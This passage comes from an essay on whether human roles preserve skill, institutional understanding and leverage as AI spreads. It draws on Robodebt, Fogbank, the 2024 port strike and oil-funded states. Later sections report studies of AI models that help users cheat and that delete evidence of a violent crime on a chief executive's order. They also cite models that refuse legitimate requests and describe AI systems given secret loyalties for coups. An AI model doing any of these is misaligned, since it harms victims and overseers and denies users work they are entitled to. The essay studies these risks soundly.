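A simple model helps show how these effects build up. Let a fully skilled person have a skill of 1 and a complete beginner a skill of 0. Each year people forget a share *d* of their skill, and they gain up to *g* from practice, depending on the share *u* of their work that they do unaided:

next year's skill = (1 − *d*) × this year's skill + *g* × *u*

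Suppose *d* and *g* are both 0.1. If an expert does all of her work unaided, her skill stays at 1 because practice replaces what she forgets. If AI takes over 80% of the work and she only reviews that part, *u* falls to 0.2. Her skill falls to 0.92 after one year and about 0.67 after five, and keeps falling toward 0.2.

| | Start | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who does 20% of the work unaided | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
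| Newcomer who does 20% unaided | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Newcomer who does everything unaided | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

A rule that only requires a human to review the AI's work guarantees that someone holds the post, but it sets no minimum for *u*. After five years, the newcomers who would eventually replace the experts would have learned almost nothing, which is Bainbridge's worry about later operators in numerical form. A regulator who tested the experts at that point might still conclude that the rule was working tolerably well.

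The numbers are invented, and real skills fade at different rates. If someone forgot only 1% of a skill each year, she could stay at 1 by doing 10% of her work unaided. Pilots' manual flying skills may be like this, while their navigation skills seem to need much more practice. The model also leaves out anything people learn from reviewing, which is too pessimistic, although the students in Balepur's study learned less from accepting and rejecting an agent's changes than from writing code.

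Some kinds of review could count as unaided work. If a radiologist has to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, she practises on every scan. This rule could preserve her skill and make her less likely to follow wrong advice, but the AI would save her much less time.

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Few people mind that accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators are reliable and anyone can check them with another calculator. The loss matters for premise 4 if people need the skill to notice a machine's mistakes or to keep an institution running without the machine.

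### Rules that require practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and said that managers who found this laughable would have to provide simulator practice instead. Armed forces face an extreme version of this problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

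Aviation has long had rules about recent practice. As Casner and colleagues described them in 2014, pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers when they could navigate by sight, but only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments, which is harder mentally. It makes sense to require more frequent practice for skills that fade faster.

But a rule about practice has to specify which skill to practise. The pilots in Casner's experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet none of them had practised navigating without the flight computer. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation to keep their skills sharp. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot, but most of those eleven left on the display that showed them how to steer. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to maintain their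 instrument-reading skills. People who practise voluntarily may tend to practise the easier parts.

Practice also has to include surprises. Seven of the pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, and argued that training should therefore teach general strategies for diagnosing problems.

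The Polish colonoscopy centres accidentally tested whether regular practice without AI maintains skill. They turned off the AI on certain dates, so their doctors did almost half of their examinations unaided, far more than most employers would accept. Detection on those days still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular days without it may not be enough to keep people performing at their best.

Days without AI could also harm patients. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same period. As AI improves, hospitals will find it harder to justify giving some patients worse care so that doctors can practise. Doctors can avoid this problem by practising on simulators, or by making their own diagnosis before the AI checks it.

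It may be hard to ensure that people practise. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer instructions. The researchers eventually switched to a platform where they could watch screen recordings. Most professionals would resent being recorded, so a regulator might do better to test periodically whether professionals can still do the task alone and let them decide how to prepare.

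A law can also require practice indirectly, by making a human do the work. Illinois therapists have to conduct their sessions themselves, so they should stay good at talking to clients. But the law lets them have AI draft treatment plans for their approval, so they could become worse at planning treatment. An AI company or clinic that wanted to weaken the law might start by asking for more exceptions like this, each of which would let therapists keep their jobs but leave them a little less to practise.

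Practice also becomes harder to justify as machines become more reliable. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. An employer whose AI fails once in ten years will be reluctant to pay for regular training in how to work without it, even though staff have no other chance to learn.

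## Whether institutions still understand what they run

Regular practice can keep employees able to work without a machine, but their institution may still not understand why its system makes the decisions it does. Suppose a benefits agency employs ten caseworkers who can each calculate an entitlement by hand. The contractor that built the agency's software for selecting claims to investigate has gone out of business, and nobody at the agency knows why the software selects one claim and not another.

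An institution can also understand more than any of its members. Probably nobody at an airline knows everything about its aircraft, but the mechanics, pilots and engineers each know a part, and they know whom to ask and which manual to open.

A practical test of institutional understanding would have three parts. Staff should be able to explain a decision to the person affected by citing the facts and the rule behind it. They should be able to find errors that recur across many cases, even when each case looks plausible on its own. And they should be able to handle at least the urgent cases for a month without the automated system. A one-day drill is too easy, because staff can let work pile up until the system comes back.

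Official inquiries have examined two such failures in detail, one in Australia's welfare system and one in the US nuclear weapons programme. Neither involved modern AI, but both help show whether keeping human staff is enough to preserve understanding.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services compared their reports with annual figures from the tax office. As Information Age explains, the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

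This method gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. For example, a shop worker might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her wages over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Compliance officers used to look into discrepancies like this and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt themselves, often years after they had earned the money. The government planned to apply the process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At two hours each, checking them by hand would have occupied about 1,000 officers for a year.

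The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry whose final report came out in July 2023, followed the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income, as the financial regulator APRA (2024) notes in its overview of the report.

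People inside the government had noticed the problem. In late 2014, before the pilot began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not comply with the law. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the scheme was creating debts that people did not owe. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, repeatedly ruled against income averaging. The scheme continued anyway, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level rulings, so they did little to warn anyone besides the claimants they helped.

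Robodebt did badly on the first part of the test, even though its formula fits in one sentence. Masterton, a claimant who went to court in 2019 to have her debt cancelled, later told the Commission that she still did not know how or why the department had raised it. On the second part, several people found the systematic error, but the department did not correct it for years. The department might have passed the third part, since its officers had done the checks before, but it would have had to pursue far fewer debts.

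This may not have been a failure of understanding. If senior officials knew that averaging was probably unlawful and used it anyway, explaining it to them again would not have helped. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and found it remarkable how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality. The department also had plenty of records. The government gave the Commission more than 958,000 documents, but direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce that the Commission had to reconstruct much of the story from emails and briefs.

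The department had staff who understood the problem and an enormous archive, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme had to answer the warnings. A rule that only an officer could raise a debt would have helped somewhat, mainly by making a scheme this large too expensive. But an officer under orders to divide annual income by 26 would have raised the same false debts by hand. One of the Commission's 57 recommendations, according to The Standard, was to set up a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. Such a body might have helped more than extra caseworkers, if the department had to act on its findings.

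### Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons programme had the opposite problem, because its managers wanted the knowledge and could not find it. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for the W76 warheads on the Navy's Trident missiles. The government demolished the plant in the 1990s, according to the Scottish newspaper The Herald. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, it had to build a new plant and work out how to make the material again.

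The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the delays that followed. It reported in 2009, in a passage quoted by Fox News, that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that "almost all staff with expertise on production had retired or left the agency".

Engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The NNSA made Fogbank a top priority that September and took another year to find a process that worked. It spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

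The original workers had not fully understood the process either. Engineers eventually discovered that Fogbank's quality depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one of the ingredients. Nobody in the 1980s had written this down because nobody had known that it mattered, so even a complete record of what the workers did would not have explained why it worked.

Some people dispute that lost expertise was the main cause of the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns to reduce nuclear weapons, argued that the GAO had documented terrible management, not a shortage of technical skill. The GAO found that the NNSA failed to effectively carry out its own plan for reducing the risk from Fogbank. The Arms Control Association also mentions an unrealistic timetable and disagreements over safety procedures. In answers the Center published, the NNSA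 said that some difficulty was normal when restarting production of such a complex material, and that losing experienced staff had made it harder.

These explanations are compatible. The NNSA had a gap in its knowledge, and better managers would have found it earlier, when it would have taken less time to fix. The NNSA says the new material is at least as good as the old, so the loss was expensive but not permanent. The NNSA also had years to recover, while a hospital or payments system that lost its AI would have days at most.

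Continuing to employ the experts would have preserved some of this knowledge, but they would have had nothing to practise on once the plant closed, and they would still have retired. The NNSA would have done better to keep making small batches, with newer staff learning from the old ones, and to test whether different supplies gave the same result. Such tests might have revealed the impurity decades earlier. Fogbank therefore supports the case for human roles better than Robodebt does, but only for roles in which people keep doing the work and teach it to others.

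### Making authors show that they understand

Theoretical computer scientists, who study mathematically what computers can and can't do efficiently, are now trying to preserve human understanding through formal rules. The committee that selects papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studied it. The committee worries about a flood of submissions, mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

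The 2027 conference reserves authorship for humans and limits each person to five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, partly so that authors have to stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. The rules therefore let AI do the work but require a human to understand it well enough to explain it.

To show this, authors must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and the editing, but a human author has to give the talk. If the authors miss the deadline, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This sanction is much stronger than those in most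 oversight rules, although it could hurt people who understand their work but explain it badly.

A video is still a weak test of understanding. Someone can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and no one can interrupt to ask why a step is necessary. Only one author has to speak, so the others may understand very little. Watching the videos should be feasible, though. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. In early November, before the video deadline, STOC listed 1,665. If the committee's 99 members divided that many videos evenly and watched each one once, each member would need between six and eight and a half hours.

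The rise in submissions also shows that a cap on each author can do little when many more people can write papers. The cap may have prevented an even larger rise, since the committee feared "many more" than 1,600 without new policies, but the total doesn't show whether it did. The committee describes all of these rules as experiments. FOCS, another leading conference in the field, has not settled on its own rules, and its organisers are following up on a November meeting with a non-binding survey that runs until January 2027.

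A proposal on academic hiring would test understanding more directly. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Departments would also check more thoroughly that candidates understand those works, for example through longer technical interviews or a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which makes it much harder to rely on a memorised explanation.

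Fortnow also doubts some of the alternatives. If departments judge candidates by their disclosures of AI use, candidates will word the disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters have become harder to interpret now that AI seems to write many of them. He suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it. Departments would also need to check the AI's judgments, most obviously by having people repeat some of the interviews.

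Careful evaluation takes time, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that its proposals on review and hiring may increase the burden on faculty for a while. But a department hires few people and keeps them for decades, so an extra day with each finalist seems worthwhile. Deciding what else to reward is harder. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it* (2026) proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, because a proof no longer shows that its author understood the mathematics.

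Others think changes like these are too small. Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, supports urgent repairs to the publication system but criticises senior colleagues who hope that slightly different rules will let their work continue much as before. The STOC rules can encourage authors to understand their own papers, but a field also needs people who know how thousands of results fit together and which to rely on.

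### Explanations on demand

One objection is that nobody needs to maintain this understanding in advance if AI can explain anything on request. Mathematicians have already had to rely on AI in this way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, had verified this proof, but the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs.

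Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, is a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one of the central constructions was meant to do, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. This is some evidence for the objection, since the AI gave an expert an explanation that human readers could not easily get from the text. But Moshkovitz knew which question to ask and what a reasonable answer would look like. A newcomer might have accepted a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

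The usual reply to the objection is that someone has to be able to judge the explanation. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which similarly expects human expertise to remain essential for assessing whether AI-generated results are reliable.

The strength of this reply depends on what else can do the checking. In mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. No such program can decide whether a benefits formula is fair or whether a parole system has misread the law. An institution could ask a second AI from another company to check the first one's explanations, which would catch many mistakes, but probably not the ones that both systems make. Trained people also accept plausible answers easily, as the Pakistani doctors did when they followed ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses.

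Still, people can often judge an explanation they could not have produced. Anyone who has worked irregular hours could see what was wrong with Robodebt's formula once someone had explained it. A chatbot that explained debt letters to claimants might have exposed the scheme much sooner. So AI explanations could help a lot with the first two parts of the test. They can't help with the third if the AI itself has failed or the institution has stopped trusting it, unless the institution has another AI to use.

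Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue between the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich, takes up an extreme version of the objection. They assume for the sake of argument that AI alone can solve any problem a human and an AI can solve together, and can explain its work better than any person could. Kontorovich still expects demand for human mathematical expertise in that world. But if AI were that good, the case for human expertise could not rest on people catching the AI's mistakes.

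Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines that an AI designs a fusion power plant of enormous capacity, based on principles that no human had thought of. The AI might prove that the design is safe, but a proof only applies to a mathematical model of the plant, and someone has to decide whether the model matches the real materials and the real reactor. Sahai accepts that AI might handle that too, and calls letting it decide "a serious position". But he objects that people would then live with enormous decisions made for reasons that no human community understands, an objection that could hold even if AI is capable of making those decisions.

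Sahai's worry about the model is performance-based, so it should fade if AI also becomes reliable at judging models. His worry about human agency is principle-based, so no improvement in AI would answer it. Someone who cares only about safe electricity can reasonably reject this second worry. Someone concerned about gradual disempowerment can't, because people who don't understand their options are poorly placed to refuse one, however good the AI's advice is.

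Even so, people can't study everything. Sahai imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year understanding one set of AI-produced ideas. If each result took a year, the 372 that OpenAI released in a single day would occupy 372 groups for a year, and more results would arrive in the meantime. He concludes that the world needs many more mathematicians. People would also have to choose which systems they most need to understand, and understanding a power plant that could fail in unfamiliar ways is much more important than understanding most theorems.

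## Whether human roles give people leverage

Understanding a harmful system is not enough to stop it. Colleen Taylor could explain what was wrong with Robodebt, but her department could go on raising false debts without her agreement. Under premise 4, people who keep their roles also keep leverage, which she lacked.

People can exert leverage by stopping production or by refusing an order. A strike costs the institution money until it gives way. An official, soldier or engineer who refuses an order may cost it very little money, but can still block a plan that depends on them. AI could weaken one kind of leverage long before the other.

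### The 2024 port strike

About 45,000 dockworkers closed the container ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024. It was their union's first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Port Strike Ends, Workers Win $24 Wage Increase* (2024). These ports handle more than half of US ocean imports, and Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks Resume with Spotlight on Automation* describes backlogs at 36 ports and a jump in shipping prices. The employers raised their proposed pay increase from about 50% to 62% over six years, according to a source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and the union suspended the strike.

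Automation was harder to settle than pay. Talks broke down in November over semi-automated cranes, and the two sides reached a deal only in January, a week before a second strike was due to begin. The resulting *Master Contract*, published by the employers' association USMX, bans fully automated terminals and container equipment until September 2030. But it defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with one person at a control desk might escape the ban.

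The rules on cranes are stricter. Employers may not use remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore. They may introduce new remotely operated cranes in the yard, where containers are stacked, but a human operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when a crane serves a ship or a truck. Each new crane must also have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

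The union can delay new technology but can't veto it. An employer must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. Unresolved issues then go to a joint committee and finally to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. Reaching the arbitrator can take about six months. If an audit finds that a terminal has broken the rules, its operator must pay $10,000 a day. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

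These terms show that workers can use their leverage to protect the roles that provide it, but only to a limited extent. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that semi-automated cranes will continue to spread, and that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 to the 116 it already has. The union also won larger "container royalties", which shippers have paid since 1960 to compensate dockworkers for jobs lost to containers. So the dockworkers used their leverage partly to slow automation and partly to get a share of the proceeds.

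Conditions in 2024 were unusually good for a strike. The employers had recently profited from a shipping boom. President Biden declined to invoke the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that presidents have used to intervene in port disputes, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union against automation. A single union represented workers from Maine to Texas, so shippers couldn't just send their cargo to another port on the same coast. The union's president, Harold Daggett, had already called for dockworkers' unions around the world to act together against automation, according to S&P Global (2023).

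Unions and employers disagree about what automation does to dockworkers. Labor Notes, which is sympathetic to unions, argues that employers want automated equipment partly to weaken strikes. USMX, which represents employers, says in *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that one terminal's volume and hours worked both nearly doubled after it installed modern cranes. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, the number of workers in the main union branch rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022 despite automation, although cargo volumes may explain the increase.

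Even if the employers are right about jobs, the dockworkers could lose leverage. A terminal might employ as many people as before, in maintenance and planning, but be able to keep loading ships for a month without them. Headcount would then be a poor measure of what a strike could achieve.

### When output depends on people

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A low elasticity means that people and machines need each other, as a pilot and an aircraft do. A high one means that either can do much of the other's work. In a standard model that gives the two equal weight, output from *L* units of human work and *M* units of machine work is proportional to

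(*L*^ρ + *M*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If employers pay for each input according to what it adds, labour's share of income is

*L*^ρ / (*L*^ρ + *M*^ρ)

Suppose there is 1 unit of human work and 100 units of machine work. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and labour's share is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and the share is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The same formula for output also shows how much output would be lost if everyone went on strike.

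| Elasticity | Machine work per unit of human work | Labour's share of income | Output lost if all people stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 17% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% | 2% |

At the low elasticity, adding machines makes people relatively scarcer and more valuable, and nothing can be produced without them. At the high elasticity, adding machines makes both wages and strikes matter less. The figures describe an imaginary economy, but they show why people can reasonably disagree about whether AI will strengthen or weaken workers.

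A law that reserves a role for humans can reduce the elasticity of substitution between people and machines in one process to zero. If only a licensed surgeon may operate, no number of surgical robots can replace the last surgeon. But a reserved role gives its holders leverage only if someone needs the output that depends on it. If all therapists in Illinois stopped work, many of their clients could talk to a general-purpose chatbot instead. A studio must hire two writers for a series, but viewers can watch something else.

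### Why labour's share could still fall to zero

The 99% figure is based on the assumption that machines can never do the human part of the work, however many there are. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes instead that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and finds that labour's share of income then falls towards zero.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so it becomes increasingly valuable if the amount of it stays fixed while the economy expands. Supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work might include producing energy, making decisions, policing and national security, while supplementary work might include literature, hospitality and judging.

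Suppose people kept some bottleneck work for themselves. As computing power grew, everything else would expand and this work would hold back growth. Its price would rise until it was worth automating, even if that took a lot of computing. Wages therefore can't rise above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. In the model, people still earn a living, and on average they earn more than before AI could do everything. But their earnings level off while the economy keeps growing, so their share of it shrinks.

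This result is about the very long run. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't exceed human brains' share of total computing power. On the estimates he cites, the world's 8 billion brains can still perform between about 8,000 and 8 million times as many calculations per second as all its computers. Computing would have to grow by that factor before the limit fell to half. Labour's share could fall much earlier for other reasons, but Restrepo's argument doesn't show that it will.

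Restrepo's model weakens the hope that the remaining human jobs will give people power. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, it implies that most jobs aren't important enough to automate, although Restrepo presents this only as a possibility. If this is right, many people could keep working because the economy can grow without them, so a strike by them would cause little disruption.

A law could interrupt this process by reserving bottleneck work for humans, a possibility the model doesn't include. If the law allowed only humans to police a country or operate its power grid, their work would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. These workers would have enormous leverage, but everyone else would have a growing reason to repeal the law.

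In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that AI can't fully replace people where customers specifically want a human, as in sport. They add that this need not stop growth, because an economy can expand through other goods. So "humanness" may protect athletes' incomes without giving them much influence over anything else. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not even receive what their work is worth. They expect that many jobs could remain cheaper for people to do for a long time, although that period would be shorter if the cost of AI fell quickly.

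Income is an incomplete measure of leverage. Judging may add little to economic growth, but a judge can stop a government from deporting someone, provided that officials obey the ruling. That power depends on other people's cooperation rather than on how much the economy would lose without courts.

### What oil-funded states show

Oil-funded governments are the closest existing example of governments that don't need their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use these "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, to illustrate what AI might do. A ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money.

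The evidence for this is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. But many Middle Eastern countries had authoritarian rulers before anyone found oil there, so comparing countries can mislead. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian.

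Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the pattern had changed during the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep much more of the revenue. They found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after that. This fits the theory quite well, because oil should free a government from its citizens only if the government gets the money. Thad Dunning has argued that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, since the rich have less to fear from poor voters when oil pays for public services.

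Norway was an established democracy when companies struck oil off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. On balance, there is better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it turns democracies into autocracies. This is moderately reassuring for democracies that adopt AI. But oil money replaces only taxes. Even the richest oil state has to recruit soldiers, police and clerks, whereas AI might replace them too.

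The Gulf states are also a counterexample to the idea that being needed protects people. Migrants make up most of the workforce in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies would quickly break down without them. Yet these workers have very little political power. They can't legally form unions, and neither country depends on any particular worker, because an employer or the state can send troublemakers home and recruit replacements abroad.

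### When soldiers and engineers refuse

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government's dependence on its security forces limits what it can do. If it antagonises soldiers and police, or harms too much of the population they come from, it risks a coup or a revolt that they won't put down. They can also refuse particular orders.

Research on uprisings suggests that refusal to follow orders matters a great deal. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to topple governments, expel occupiers or break away from a state, and found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Part of this association probably arises because soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that already seems to be losing. Still, a government probably could not survive mass protests for long if nobody would enforce its orders.

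An isolated refusal achieves much less. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, he spent years in prison, and other commanders carried out the crackdown. Rulers can also choose forces unlikely to refuse. Bahrain's monarchy has recruited many of its police abroad and largely excluded the country's Shia majority from its security forces. During the 2011 protests it also brought in Saudi troops.

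In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees had changed what their own company did, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

AI could let a ruler do without loyal people. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons.

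Reserving military roles for humans mainly guards against AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, since the leader could not replace the army with obedient machines. It does less to guard against AI systems with secret loyalties. Human soldiers who rely on AI for maps, communications and intelligence could help a coup without realising it. They might believe they were protecting the parliament because a compromised system gave them false reports that someone else was attacking it.

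### Whether AI agents refuse

If AI systems refused wrongful orders as often as people do, replacing officials would matter less. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a die roll determined a payment of 1 to 6 cents, so anyone reporting the rolls could earn more by lying. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a person or machine that would report the rolls on their behalf, then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4.

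*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that almost all the human and AI agents followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a second game, which involved evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% and 61%. People refused even though they could earn a bonus for complying. The other models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly complied. Adding a warning reduced cheating, but to be most effective it had to forbid the specific behaviour.

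Even a moderate rate of refusal can protect people if a plan needs many participants. If each person has a 42% chance of going along with a wrongful order and decides independently, the chance that ten people all do so is about 1 in 6,000. For ten agents that each comply 93% of the time, the chance is nearly one half. Real people influence one another, and conspirators choose whom to ask, so the true chance that all ten people comply is much higher than 1 in 6,000. But copies of a single AI model are even less independent, since an order that works on one copy will probably work on them all.

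The experiment also suggests that AI makes it easier to give a wrongful order. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they could delegate the job to a machine by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only 12% to 16% chose complete honesty. The dial let them get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. A minister who wants officials to break the law usually has to tell at least one of them, who can then object or talk to a journalist, whereas with an AI the minister might only have to set an ambitious target.

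The human figures probably overstate how often people refuse in real institutions. Participants risked only a few cents and had no boss, career or colleagues to worry about, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may face prison. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, from the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the most powerful electric shock because a man in a lab coat told them to.

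The AI models in the study are also old. In *I must delete the evidence* (January 2026), Rivasseau gave 16 models a far more serious order. Each model monitored messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect the company's profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to confront the chief executive, and then called for help, bleeding, from the basement. The chief executive told the AI to delete everything the employee had written that day.

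Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. Four models never obeyed: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had usually been willing to cheat over a few cents, but it always refused to cover up a violent crime. Seven models deleted messages every time, and about two-thirds of all runs ended in deletion. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, destroyed the evidence in all ten. The experiment had no human comparison group, and some of the models may have recognised that they were being tested. But the variation shows that AI models don't have to be obedient.

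A model that often refuses requests may still refuse the wrong people, and an official who did the same would not be much use to people resisting a dictator. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected 14,650 responses to requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or ought to have had an exception. One case involved a journalist living under authoritarian censorship. Models refused 75% of the time. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in more than half of their responses, so they often seem to have understood the problem and declined to help anyway.

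Models don't reliably refuse to help the censors either. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with eight of 18 requests related to disinformation and censorship, the lowest rate of any category tested. Developers may be able to train models to recognise and refuse unlawful orders, but a government that controlled the training could remove that behaviour from every copy at once, which it couldn't do with human soldiers.

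### When people use leverage badly

People can use leverage for corruption and privilege as easily as for the public good. An official whose signature a builder needs can demand a bribe for it. In 1953 New York and New Jersey set up a commission to fight organised crime on their docks, where gangsters had profited from controlling who got work. Kulveit and colleagues list, as one reason governments will want AI, that it could give them officials who never take bribes.

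The current port contract raises a milder version of this objection. The union wanted an extra worker for each crane, whom gCaptain, a shipping news site, described as someone who would earn $100,000 to $150,000 a year to watch the crane work. That description is too harsh for the operators of new cranes, because the final contract gives them real control over the cargo. But importers pay for the staffing rules and pass some of the cost on to customers, most of whom earn less than a senior dockworker. The public gets little say in return, because the union bargains for its members.

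People can also abuse the power to refuse. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who had murdered Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men later admitted the killing in a magazine interview. The jurors used the same freedom that lets a jury protect a dissident from an unjust prosecution. Similarly, an army can carry out a coup as well as refuse to support one.

These cases weaken any argument that treats human leverage as good in itself. A society can limit the abuse by letting people appeal to a second official, rotating staff or allowing courts to overrule officials. But each of these remedies makes officials easier to bypass, including an honest one who is blocking something terrible. The best compromise probably depends on the role. It makes sense to let an applicant bypass a clerk who withholds a building permit, but much less sense to let a president bypass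 all the generals who refuse to arrest the opposition.

### Which roles carry power

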